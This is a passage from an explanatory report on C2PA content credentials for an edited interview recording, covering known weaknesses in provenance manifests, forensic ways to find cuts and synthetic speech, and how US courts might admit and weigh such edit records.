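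Both manifests passed the signature check, and the detector still found the AI watermark in the picture with the misleading manifest. The researchers did not steal a key or break any cryptography. C2PA requires a source type with c2pa.created, but the misleading manifest avoided that requirement by presenting the picture as an edited version of something that already existed. The researchers used their own certificates, so a validator relying on C2PA's trust list would not give these manifests its highest rating. However, an ordinary program with a trusted certificate could also omit the source type.

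Nemecek and colleagues sort the possible results like this:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark detected | Their name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content |
| Yes, with AI disclosed | Yes | Verified synthetic |
| Yes, without AI disclosed | Yes | Authenticated fake |

A validator and a watermark detector normally work separately, so neither would detect the last case. The researchers combined the two checks and classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. Their detector counted the watermark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits matched, a level that random bits would reach less than once in a trillion attempts. The perfect score is therefore less surprising, because the researchers knew exactly which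 watermark to look for, while an examiner with an unknown file usually does not.

The experiment covered only still images, but the same contradiction could occur in sound. If a voice generator watermarked the four-second AI phrase and the edit list mentioned only noise reduction, the watermark would be evidence that the list was incomplete. The phrase makes up 0.7% of the 585-second interview, so a detector that averages its result over the whole file might miss it. A detector that checks short passages would be more useful, since it could also show where to listen.

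The watermark detector may also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The posters may be mistaken, since someone can use an AI feature in a photo app without realising it, but a court should not treat the detector's result as conclusive either.

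Someone who wants to discredit a genuine interview could even add an AI watermark to it. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which signal is false.

### Staged and replayed scenes

A signing camera can accurately record how a file was made even when the scene was staged to deceive. If an actor plays a witness, the c2pa.created action and the digitalCapture source type are both correct, because the camera did record a person speaking. They are also correct if a signing audio recorder captures a synthetic voice played through a loudspeaker, because the recorder did capture real sound waves.

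Replay is particularly damaging to an edit list because the new recording doesn't carry over the earlier edits. If the 585-second interview, with its cut and its AI phrase, is played on a monitor in front of a signing camera, the new file's manifest begins with c2pa.created and contains no edits. Even a declaration that this new list is complete would be true, since nobody has edited the new recording. The interview's original edit list, however detailed, is not linked to the new file.

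Some Sony cameras record depth information, which can help reveal that the camera filmed a flat screen. The standard has no equivalent for sound. An audio examiner may hear the echoes of two rooms, one from the interview and one from the replay, but these could be hard to detect if the recording has very little echo or has been through heavy noise reduction.

### Compromised cameras and phones

A camera may sign a false photograph even if its secret key is safe. In late August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III with a firmware update. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without credentials, and sign the result as authentic. Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, discovered the flaw, and in his test the unsigned image made up most of the signed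 picture.

Nikon had suspended the service by 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then confirmed it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Revoking them was responsible, but it also affected photographers who had used the feature honestly.

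The flaw both produced a false claim of origin and left an edit out of the record. Merging two pictures is an edit, and an accurate record would have named both pictures and their sources. Instead, the signed history began after the merge. A video camera with a comparable flaw could sign old footage mixed with new.

Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that an attacker who has taken control of an Android phone can make it sign an AI-generated image or video as a genuine capture, even though the Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme.

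Whoever controls a signing device can also control the edit list. They could attach an empty list, or one that mentions only noise reduction, to a heavily edited interview. Someone who stole an editing program's signing key could do the same under that program's name. A court would then have to rely on evidence outside the manifest, such as the original recording or the device itself.

### The 2026 security study

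In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz, Alan Sherman and colleagues examine weaknesses in C2PA's own design. They analyse version 2.2 of the standard, several validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, and test credentials they made with Google's Pixel 10. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County; one works at the US National Security Agency, and Krawetz develops forensic software.

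Part of the work used formal methods: the researchers modeled the steps of the signing process mathematically and then searched for attacks. In such a model, an attacker can usually intercept, replace and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. According to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, this approach was attractive because earlier critics had identified possible problems with C2PA but none had tested it with a formal model.

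For an edit list, the results come down to two statements about a manifest with assertions A and time-stamp T:

- If a validator accepts A, the claim generator signed A.
- If a validator accepts T, the claim generator agreed on T.

The first statement held in the model, but the second did not. An edit list is an assertion, so nobody can delete a cut from it without detection after signing, as long as the key is safe.

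In a February 2026 talk, the researchers said that C2PA achieved its limited goal of making changes to assertions detectable. By April, they had concluded that the specifications and products failed to achieve even C2PA's own security goals. These conclusions are compatible if the April one also covers compromised keys, which validators may continue to accept.

All four illustrated examples in the researchers' summary are still images, but several of the weaknesses lie in parts of C2PA that are the same for every type of media:

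| Finding | Example | Does it apply to audio and video? |
|---|---|---|
| People can replace time-stamps | A picture with an altered date | Yes, because the signing process is the same |
| Validators need not check for revoked certificates | An AI image signed by a Nikon Z6 III | Yes, because the certificate rules are the same |
| Some metadata is outside the hash | A Pixel photo with a false location | Sometimes, depending on what each file excludes |
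| Validators disagree | The same Nikon image | Probably, but the examples do not test it |
| Credentials stop validating | An image from Arizona's state government | Yes, if the certificate expires and no trusted time-stamp protects the signature |
| The conformance programme lacks technical review | The programme's own rules | Yes, for products that use the same programme |

#### Time-stamps

Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace the time-stamp with another. The researchers did this with a picture, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

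An honest authority gives only the current time, so a replacement time-stamp from one can only make the signature look newer. That could still matter in a trial. If the editor signed the interview on 2 June and someone replaced the time-stamp on 20 June, the edits might appear to have been made after a court order to preserve the recording. The list of edits would be unchanged, but the parties could disagree about when the editor finished it. The researchers recommend putting time-stamped evidence inside the signed data, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

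#### Revoked and expired certificates

C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. The method it permits, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, queries an online service about a particular certificate, which may reveal what someone is checking. C2PA forbids the main alternative, a downloadable list of revoked certificates. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that the list protects privacy better, since a person who downloads all of it does not reveal which entry they need.

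Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on an AI image as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* had already warned that other checking sites still accepted the false images and that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

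Anyone who holds a compromised certificate can sign an entirely new edit list. A strict revocation check would help, but a validator that accepts signatures with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation may also accept forgeries signed in that period.

Expiry can cause the opposite problem, where a validator rejects an honest record. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers compare this with US rules that require people to keep election records for 22 months and some financial records for 25.

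If this happened to the detective's interview, the edit list would still be there, and an examiner could still check its signature mathematically. But the examiner would have to explain to the court why a tool reports an error. Besides time-stamping each signature, the police can save a full validation report as soon as they receive the file.

#### Unprotected metadata and disagreeing validators

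Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's GPS location outside the hash so that a user can remove it later. Researchers changed the location, and the ProofMode validator displayed the false one without detecting the change. Buchanan later used the same general weakness to make a photo appear older than it was (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026).

Changing these bytes does not alter the edit list, but it can change other information that a court reads alongside the list, such as where the detective recorded the interview. The parts excluded from a video file differ from those excluded from a still image, so the Pixel result may not apply to video. An examiner should check that no exclusion in the actual MP4 covers sound, picture or data that controls how the video plays.

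The researchers attribute the disagreements between validators partly to missing version numbers and to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. Validators even gave conflicting results on whether AI had generated an image. With an edit list, one tool may display an entry that another omits. An expert should compare the results of at least two validators and then read the raw list, especially if one validator reports no edits.

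#### The conformance programme

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, C2PA bases certification largely on what companies report about their own products. Nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. The researchers studied an early version of the programme, so the rules may have changed. The criticism is still serious, because people can mistake a place on C2PA's list for independent approval.

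A test export shows what an editing program logs more reliably than a certificate does. The Pixel 10 complied with the standard and held the programme's highest rating when researchers examined it, yet its first version left important metadata out of the signed claim.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. That is good advice if a lawyer offers a credential as the only proof that a recording is genuine. It is a weaker reason to ignore an edit list, because a recorded cut at second 120 still gives an examiner something specific to compare with the original.

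### What C2PA and manufacturers have answered

Critics sometimes test C2PA for more than it promises in its security guidance. It aims to prevent unauthorised tampering with content and manifests, and acknowledges that it offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely. Unlogged effects, gaps and staged scenes fall outside that promise. Revoked keys that still work are harder to excuse, because someone can use them to produce a record that appears authorised.

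Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the researchers' suggestions. The researchers do not list which ones in their published summary, but they say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The stricter rule in version 2.4 on declaring whether a list is complete helps with honest omissions but not with a compromised key. C2PA is not known to have replied directly to the study.

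Some validators have since improved. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that an update for Drupal, a system for building websites, fixed several problems that could cause a wrong trust verdict, although important limitations remain.

Apple took a different approach with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes an optional mode in which the camera sensor signs the raw picture before any other part of the phone can change it. Each sensor has its own secret key, which never leaves the sensor. Apple also records the earliest and latest possible times of capture.

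The user can keep this reference picture and compare it with an edited version. For a disputed edit, the comparison may be more reliable than a list of edits, because it can reveal changes that no program logged. Apple also analyses the raw data for signs of fraud and can revoke a suspicious sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this analysis detects a photograph of a screen. The feature he describes is for photographs, so it would not protect the detective's video or its sound.

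## How much of the original can be recovered from the record

Comparing an edited recording with its original can reveal changes that no program logged, but only if someone has kept the original. A content credential does not normally contain the original. The credential on the detective's shortened interview describes the phone's recording and includes a hash that would identify it, but the hash is only 32 bytes long, too short to rebuild the recording from.

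### What the edited file carries about the original

If the phone signed its recording and the editing program copied the phone's manifest, a lawyer can learn a fair amount about the 600-second original from the 585-second file:

| Part of the record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Metadata in the phone's manifest | The phone's model, the date and perhaps the location |
| Time-stamp on the phone's signature | A date by which the recording existed |
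| Hard binding | Whether a file that someone produces later is the original |
| Title of the ingredient | Often the original's file name, which a lawyer can ask for |
| Thumbnail | One picture from the original |
| Fingerprint | Whether a compressed copy probably has the same content |
| The editing program's list of actions | The changes that the program recorded |
| Asset reference | An address where someone stored a copy |

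Only the hard binding and a list of actions are mandatory.

A thumbnail is weak evidence of what the original video contained. At 25 frames a second, the interview has 15,000 frames, and the thumbnail shows one of them, without sound. It could still matter if the editor cropped out a second officer who is visible in the thumbnail. C2PA recommends that an editing program reuse the thumbnail in the original's manifest and create a new one only if there is none. An expert should check whether the phone or the editing program made the thumbnail, because the phone's signature covers the thumbnail only if the phone made it.

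A fingerprint can be more useful. In C2PA's format, each fingerprint can cover a stretch of the recording, with its start and end given in milliseconds. If the phone stored one for every five seconds, three would cover the 15 seconds that the editor cut. If the witness still has a compressed copy of the full interview in a messaging app, its hash would not match the phone's, but an examiner could compare the three fingerprints with the copy's to see whether it probably contains the same passage.

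All of this depends on whether the phone signed the recording. If it did not, a validator reports the ingredient's provenance as unknown, and the record does not have to contain a hash of the original. A title such as "interview.mp4" might then be the only clue to which file the editor opened.

### Addresses and embedded copies

C2PA's asset reference assertion gives one or more addresses for a copy of the file described by the manifest containing the assertion. In the phone's manifest, it would lead to the 600-second recording, but in the editing program's manifest, it would lead to the 585-second export. Google (2026) publishes code for this assertion, based on version 2.4 of the standard. In that code, each reference must include an address and may include a description, but it has no hash. A lawyer who downloads the file can instead check it against the hard binding in the same manifest.

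The phone is unlikely to have the address where the police will store its recording. The police could add the address in an update manifest after uploading the original and before anyone starts editing. The address may still stop working before the trial.

A stronger option is for the editing program to use the ingredient assertion's data field, which can hold a web address and a hash of the exact file at that address. This would identify the original even if the phone had not signed it. C2PA's examples for the field are AI prompts and models, but the field's description does not restrict it to them.

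The same field can point to a copy inside the manifest, so a content credential could, in principle, contain the whole original. At 10 megabits per second, a copy of the interview would add 750 megabytes to the file. Later programs would also copy the original into their own versions unless someone redacted it, and every public copy would include the 15 seconds that the editor removed. For most interviews, a hash and a sealed copy elsewhere make more sense.

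Manifest repositories return manifests, not recordings, so they do not provide a way to recover the original. Version 2.4 adds a repository receipt. Google (2026) defines a structure for it that includes the repository's address, the manifest's identifier and a cryptographic proof of the deposit, but no field for the recording.

A repository can help expose a false history. In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes someone who takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest and presents it as new. A news producer uses a fingerprint or watermark to find the earlier manifest, which has an older timestamp. The producer then has good reason to reject the new story and ask the person who filmed the video for the original.

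### Checking an ingredient without its file

A validator that opens the shortened interview can check the phone's manifest but, according to C2PA, not its hard binding. Checking the binding requires every protected byte of the original 600-second file. The export re-encoded the remaining 585 seconds, so their bytes no longer match the original.

If nobody has redacted the phone's manifest, C2PA allows the validator to check it in either of two ways:

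- The full method checks the phone's signature, time-stamp, certificate and remaining assertions.
- The quick method hashes the phone's manifest and compares the result with the hash that the editing program stored.

The quick method relies on the editing program having checked the phone's signature properly at import. An expert should therefore find out which method the software used, or export the phone's manifest and check the signature separately.

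The validator's report may also contain old results. If a result that the editing program saved at import is missing from the validator's own findings, the validator must add it to its report. A report from December could therefore include the code assertion.bmffHash.match for the phone's recording, although the editing program made that comparison in June and nobody has repeated it.

That June result is still useful because the editing program had the original at the time. But an expert should present it as the program's statement and look for the specific code for the content hash check. C2PA's own example of saved results includes successful checks of the signature, certificate and time-stamp, but not of the content hash.

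### When someone produces the original

Suppose the police find the phone's file on a backup drive. An examiner can now test the hash that the validator could not:

1. Make a working copy and leave the file on the drive unchanged.
2. Validate the copy against its own manifest.
3. Check that this is the same manifest as the one in the shortened interview, by comparing identifiers and signatures.
4. Compare the two recordings.

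If the hash matches, the protected parts of the file are exactly those the phone signed, even if the file spent a year on an unprotected drive.

A mismatch is harder to interpret because, as C2PA acknowledges, a validator cannot determine whether someone changed the file or the manifest belongs to a different one. The backup software might also have converted the video, or removed its manifest and so shifted the remaining data. If the data only moved, the examiner may still be able to verify the sound and picture with one form of the BMFF hash, because the hashes of the media pieces do not include their position in the file.

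This form also helps when the original is damaged. The phone can start each piece at a point where a player can begin decoding the video. If part of the backup is unreadable, the examiner could verify the surviving pieces separately. These might include the missing 15 seconds, even if the whole file no longer validates.

### From output time back to source time

With the careful list of edits from the earlier example, a reader can convert any time u in the shortened interview to a time in the original:

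- source time = u, if u is less than 120
- source time = u + 15, if u is 120 or more.

The AI phrase at 285–289 therefore corresponds to 300–304 in the phone's recording.

If there are several cuts, the reader adds to u the lengths of all the cuts before u in the output. Suppose the editor also removed seconds 400 to 410 of the original. That join appears at second 385 of the output because the earlier cut removed 15 seconds. After that join, the reader adds 25 seconds, so second 500 of the output corresponds to second 525 of the original.

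A change of speed needs one more step. If source seconds 60 to 70 play at half speed and fill output seconds 60 to 80, each of those output seconds covers half a source second. Output second 74 corresponds to 60 + (74 − 60) × 0.5, or source second 67.

These formulas tell a lawyer which part of the original to request. They do not recover anything that was there:

| Edit | From the careful list alone | With the original | If the original is lost |
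|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second cut | Its position and length | The missing words and pictures | Both are gone |
| AI phrase | Its position and perhaps the AI model | What the witness really said | The original sound is gone |
| Noise reduction | The track and perhaps the software | Every sound that the filter weakened or removed | Some quiet sounds are gone |

The only possible trace of the words that the AI phrase replaced is in the picture. The editor replaced only the sound, so the video still shows the witness's mouth during those four seconds. Lip-reading can't reliably restore a sentence, but an obvious mismatch between the lips and the AI phrase could support a challenge to the phrase.

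Noise reduction is only partly reversible, even if the editor saved all the settings. If the simple filter described earlier gave a result Y above zero, an examiner can recover the original strength X by adding back α times the noise strength N:

X = Y + αN

With α = 1.5 and N = 10, the witness's original strength of 60 can be recovered from the filtered strength of 45. When the filtered strength is zero, X could have been anything from 0 to 15. That range includes both the whisper, at 14, and the bare noise, at 10, so no calculation from that result can show whether a second officer whispered an answer to the witness.

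### If the list contains only "edited"

If the program had written only c2pa.opened and c2pa.edited, the phone's manifest and hash would still be there, so a lawyer could identify the original. But the reader could not convert times between the edited file and the original.

The phone's manifest may indicate how much time is missing. If the phone hashed the media in pieces, the manifest gives the number of pieces and sometimes their sizes in bytes. If each piece is a two-second fragment, the manifest for a 600-second interview would list 300 of them. Anyone who knows the fragment length could work out that a 585-second version is probably about 15 seconds short.

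Sizes in bytes are less reliable, because the cut removed only 2.5% of the interview and a phone's bitrate can easily vary by more than that as people move. Neither method shows where the cut is.

A vague list of edits matters much less if the examiner has the original. The examiner can slide one soundtrack along the other until they line up. They match with no shift for the first 120 seconds and only with a 15-second shift after that, which reveals the cut. The examiner can then subtract one aligned soundtrack from the other and listen to what remains. Most of it would be the hiss that the filter removed, but at 285–289 seconds there would be two different voices.

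The careful list would save the examiner time in that case. If the police have deleted the original, the list may be the only evidence of the cut.

The court could receive even less than the vague list. C2PA advises against replacing all the earlier manifests in a file, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove the capture and editing details and leave only its own information. The court would then have the publisher's name but no hash to identify the phone's recording.

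### Systems that keep the original

Other systems are better at preserving the original, or at showing exactly which parts of it an editor used:

| System | Does it keep the original? | Does it show the edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit decision list | No | Cuts and sources, on both timelines |
| Project file | Usually only a link to it | Most edits and their settings |
| Evidence-management system | Yes, if someone uploaded it | Only edits made inside the system, as a rule |
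| Hashed archive | Yes | Not edits made elsewhere |
| Original preservation image | Yes, for a photograph | Through comparison |

An edit decision list is a short text file that one editing program can use to rebuild another's cuts. A simplified version for the interview looks like this:

```
001 PHONE   V C 00:00:00:00 00:02:00:00 00:00:00:00 00:02:00:00
002 PHONE   V C 00:02:15:00 00:10:00:00 00:02:00:00 00:09:45:00
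003 PHONE   A C 00:00:00:00 00:02:00:00 00:00:00:00 00:02:00:00
004 PHONE   A C 00:02:15:00 00:05:00:00 00:02:00:00 00:04:45:00
005 AIVOICE A C 00:00:00:00 00:00:04:00 00:04:45:00 00:04:49:00
006 PHONE   A C 00:05:04:00 00:10:00:00 00:04:49:00 00:09:45:00
```

V stands for video, A for audio and C for a straight cut. The first pair of times gives the position in the source, and the second pair gives the position in the output, both in hours, minutes, seconds and frames. A reader can see that the picture skips from 2:00 to 2:15 and that four seconds of sound came from another file. Because the record includes both timelines, it is clear which one each time refers to.

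The list does not describe the noise filter. An examiner needs the project file for that. The editing program uses this file to reopen the work, and the file normally stores the filter's settings. If someone has deleted the phone's recording, the project will open with a gap where the interview should be.

Ordinary edit decision lists and project files have no signature, so an editor could change them before handing them over. As a simple remedy, an editing program could use C2PA's embedded data assertion to put the six lines above in the manifest and sign them with everything else. The lines take up less than 500 bytes and would give a court more usable information about the cut than many valid action lists do.

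An evidence-management system, by contrast, typically stores the uploaded file as an untouched master, gives users copies to work on, and logs who opened or exported them. Police can later use the master's hash to check that it has not changed. Archivists call this property fixity. FADGI, a US government initiative on digitisation, describes checksums and cryptographic hashes as the most common tools for checking fixity, and lists expected file size and file count as more basic ones. A file-size check would miss a replaced phrase if the new file were the same size.

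The log needs protection too. A system can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

If someone deletes the entry for an export, the next entry's hash no longer matches. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the police should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party. The log starts only when the recording is uploaded, so if a detective shortened an interview before then, the system would preserve only the shortened version.

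Human rights archives try to keep the original recoverable by preserving footage from the time it is recorded. eyeWitness to Atrocities, an initiative of the International Bar Association, provides an app that records footage with its hash and metadata and sends it to a secure repository. Starling Lab, which Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation set up, combines signed capture with several stored copies and registers hashes on public ledgers. A ledger entry can show that a file existed by a certain date but, like the hash in a manifest, it can't be used to reconstruct the file if every copy is lost.

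For photographs, the edited file can also keep the original. C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 supports Original Preservation Images, which are part of Exif, a metadata standard that most cameras use. The original can be stored in the manifest or in a separate part of the file, and the validator checks its hash. The same feature for video would solve much of the detective's problem, but the validation rules in version 2.3 list only the image type.

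### Finding edits without a record

Without the original or a list of edits, an examiner has to look for traces of editing in the recording itself. Mains electricity produces a hum of about 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in the United States, and many recorders pick it up. A cut can make the hum jump to a different point in its cycle. If the hum is at 50.01 hertz, cutting 15 seconds removes 750.15 cycles, so the hum jumps by 0.15 of a cycle, or 54 degrees. At exactly 50 hertz, the same cut removes 750 complete cycles and causes no jump.

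The hum that mains electricity leaves in a recording drifts slightly in frequency as supply and demand change. If the examiner has a log of the local grid's frequency for the day of the recording, the hum should follow the same pattern. If 15 seconds were cut, the hum would skip 15 seconds ahead in the log at that point. This can reveal the position and length of a cut, but the editor's noise filter may have removed the hum.

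Compression can also leave traces. Many phones compress sound with AAC in blocks of 1,024 samples. At 48,000 samples a second, the missing 15 seconds span 703.125 blocks, so the block boundaries after the cut are offset by 128 samples from those before it. An examiner may be able to detect this offset in the exported file if the noise filter and the second compression have not hidden it.

Video has a similar pattern, because the phone stores some frames whole and the others as differences from other frames. The cut removed 375 frames, which would disturb the pattern if the phone stored every thirtieth frame whole, but not if it stored every twenty-fifth, because 375 is a multiple of 25. Examiners therefore combine several methods and also listen for sudden changes in echo or background noise.

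A cut is often easier to find than a good synthetic phrase, which may not leave a gap in time. Detectors of synthetic speech look for sounds that voice generators produce and human speakers do not. A detector trained on last year's generators may miss speech from a newer one, and compression can remove the details it needs, so no single accuracy figure applies to every disputed recording. An expert who relies on a detector should test it on speech recorded with phones similar to the one used for the disputed recording, after the same filtering and compression.

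Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms in a long recording. Suppose it checks each second of the 585-second interview, finds every synthetic second and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag the four synthetic seconds and about six genuine ones, so most of the flagged seconds would be real speech. Four flagged seconds in a row are stronger evidence than four scattered ones, though a cough or a slammed door could also cause false alarms in several neighbouring seconds.

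## How courts admit and weigh a record of edits

A jury sees a list of edits only if the judge admits it as evidence. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether a content credential is admissible or how much weight it deserves. A lawyer using one would have to rely on the general rules of evidence, which were written with witnesses, documents and simpler machines in mind.

Suppose the witness tells a different story at trial in a US federal court, and the prosecution wants to challenge the new account by playing the detective's shortened interview. The editing program recorded the 15-second cut and the noise reduction. For now, assume that nobody has added an AI-generated phrase.

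### Showing that the recording is genuine

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the prosecution claims. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge does not decide whether the recording is genuine, and a jury can still reject it after the judge admits it.

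The detective could probably meet this standard in a few minutes without any credential. Rule 901(b)(1) allows testimony from a witness with knowledge, so he could say that he filmed the interview, recognises both voices and has checked the shortened version.

How much the witness has to say depends on how the prosecution describes the file. The edit list contradicts a claim that the file is the complete interview, but supports a claim that it is the interview with 15 seconds removed and the hiss reduced. A lawyer should therefore read the list before describing the exhibit to the judge. The detective or the editor would still have to explain why someone removed those 15 seconds, since the list gives no reason unless someone typed one.

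The credential would matter more if the detective had died or forgotten the interview. Rule 901(b)(4) lets a party use an item's distinctive characteristics to authenticate it. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance* (2007), a federal court in Maryland treated hash values and metadata as possible examples. The phone's signed manifest contains both. The prosecution would need one witness to connect the phone to the detective and probably another to explain the validator's report.

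### Showing that the edit list is accurate

The prosecution may also want to use the list alone to prove, for example, that nobody made a second cut. A valid signature shows only that the list is unchanged. To show that the list was originally accurate, the prosecution could use Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result.

An engineer from the software company could describe how the program logs edits, or an examiner could test the same version. If the examiner made 300 known edits and the program recorded all of them, the true rate of missed edits would probably be below 1%. (With no errors in n independent tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.) The test edits would have to resemble the disputed ones, because 300 ordinary cuts would be poor evidence that the program logs changes made by plug-ins.

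Federal courts seldom discuss Rule 901(b)(9) in writing. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, reports that a search of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, found 19 opinions issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 on authentication under the rule.

| Question | Number of opinions |
|---|---|
| Type of case | 12 civil, 7 criminal |
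| Court | 16 district courts, 3 courts of appeals |
| Outcome | Evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12; excluded, or wrongly admitted, in 7 |
| Who raised the rule | The court in 10, the party opposing the evidence in 8, the party offering it in 2 |
| Other methods of authentication mentioned | A witness with knowledge in 13, self-authentication under Rule 902(11)–(14) in 5, distinctive characteristics in 4 |
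| No other method mentioned | 3 |

The evidence came mostly from phones, computers and similar electronics. Six opinions dealt with documents people had compiled from such devices, six with data or messages taken directly from them, and four with images of what a device displayed. Other opinions concerned evidence such as an electronically signed arbitration agreement and an Apple AirTag a witness had used to track missing mail. Only one involved AI, which had allegedly decrypted and organised a set of messages.

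In 17 of the 19 cases in the sample, the party offering the evidence did not rely on Rule 901(b)(9), and in ten of those the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. This suggests that a party with a good witness rarely needs the rule. The sample can't show how often lawyers use it, because it leaves out every case in which a judge ruled orally or nobody objected.

Some of the individual rulings are more useful for predicting how a judge would treat an edit list. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. But the study also cites the AirTag case, in which a court allowed device data through a witness who did not know how the device worked internally. A judge who followed the Mississippi approach would want evidence about how accurately the program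 logs edits, and a certificate that only confirmed the signature would not be enough.

The study also criticises Rule 901(b)(9) for mixing authentication (whether this is the list that the program wrote) with reliability (whether the list is correct). Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal the rule for this reason. The study concludes that the rule should perhaps stay for now, because it may be the only check on the accuracy of computer records, such as edit lists, that a party offers without an expert.

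### Using certificates instead of live witnesses

Since December 2017, a party has been able to replace some of this testimony with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The signer must be qualified to give the same information in court, and the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

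The two rules suit different parts of the interview's history:

- Under Rule 902(14), an examiner could certify that the police copy of the 600-second original has the same hash as the file on the phone.
- Under Rule 902(13), an engineer or examiner could certify that the editing program generated the edit list and that its logging is accurate.

Rule 902(14) covers copying, so it would not cover the edit that shortened the original interview. For the copy, the examiner should hash the whole file rather than rely on C2PA's hard binding, which leaves out some bytes.

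A certificate settles only authenticity. Furman's committee notes that Rule 902(13) does not guarantee reliability, and the defence could still argue that the program misses edits. In one case in the Texas Law Review study, a federal court in New York declined to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts and research, has noted that the court arguably confused authenticity with reliability. A cautious prosecutor would cover both in the certificate and still have the engineer available to testify.

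The Constitution also limits the use of certificates in criminal trials. The Supreme Court has accepted that an official may authenticate an existing record in writing, but it has not accepted that an analyst may create new evidence against a defendant without facing questions. A certificate can probably state that the program generated the list of edits, but a claim that the list shows the editor removed nothing important needs a witness.

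### The original and the missing 15 seconds

Rule 1002 normally requires the original recording to prove what it contains. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. Under Rule 1001, a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original, so an exact copy of the phone's file qualifies. The shortened interview does not reproduce the whole original, though a judge might accept it as a duplicate of the passages that remain.

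The credential helps both sides here because it identifies the original and shows where the two versions differ. The prosecution would still need someone to testify that the remaining passages match, preferably after comparing them.

If the original is lost or destroyed, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its contents, unless the party offering that evidence caused the loss in bad faith. The list could establish that an editor had the 600-second file on 2 June. Evidence of who later deleted it, and why, would have to come from the police and their storage logs. In a civil case, Civil Procedure Rule 37(e) lets a judge impose penalties if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence it should have kept.

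The defence has its own remedy under Rule 106. When one side plays part of a statement, the other can require that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Since December 2023 the defence can do this even over a hearsay objection. A judge should readily require a missing passage in which the witness says "No, that was his brother", but the defence has no good argument for including one in which the witness only asks for a glass of water.

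This may be the edit list's best use in a trial, because the defence can see from the entry for seconds 120 to 135 that a passage is missing. The defence still needs the original recording to supply the words or, without it, someone who was in the room, since the amended rule also covers unrecorded statements.

If the prosecution has the original recording, it can avoid much of this dispute by offering the original as evidence. It could then play the cleaned version as an illustrative aid under Rule 107, in force since December 2024. Such an aid helps the jury follow the evidence, but jurors may not normally take it into the jury room. The judge could use the edit list to see how the aid differs from the original.

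### Entries that a person typed

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement, so an entry that software writes automatically is generally not hearsay. A party may still have to show that the software works.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates. The court held that a marker the program had placed and labelled automatically was not hearsay. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed the marker and typed the label.

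By that reasoning, a c2pa.trimmed entry with a range of 120 to 135 is not hearsay if the program wrote it when the editor made the cut. The description "noise reduction only, no speech removed" is hearsay if an assistant typed it and the prosecution offers it to prove that no speech is missing. Whether an action name is hearsay depends on whether the program or a person chose it.

C2PA's division into created and gathered assertions does not settle whether an entry is a person's statement, because a sentence that a person typed is still that person's statement even if the signer vouches for it. The division may help a lawyer find entries that came from elsewhere, but somebody familiar with the program has to explain how each entry got into the record.

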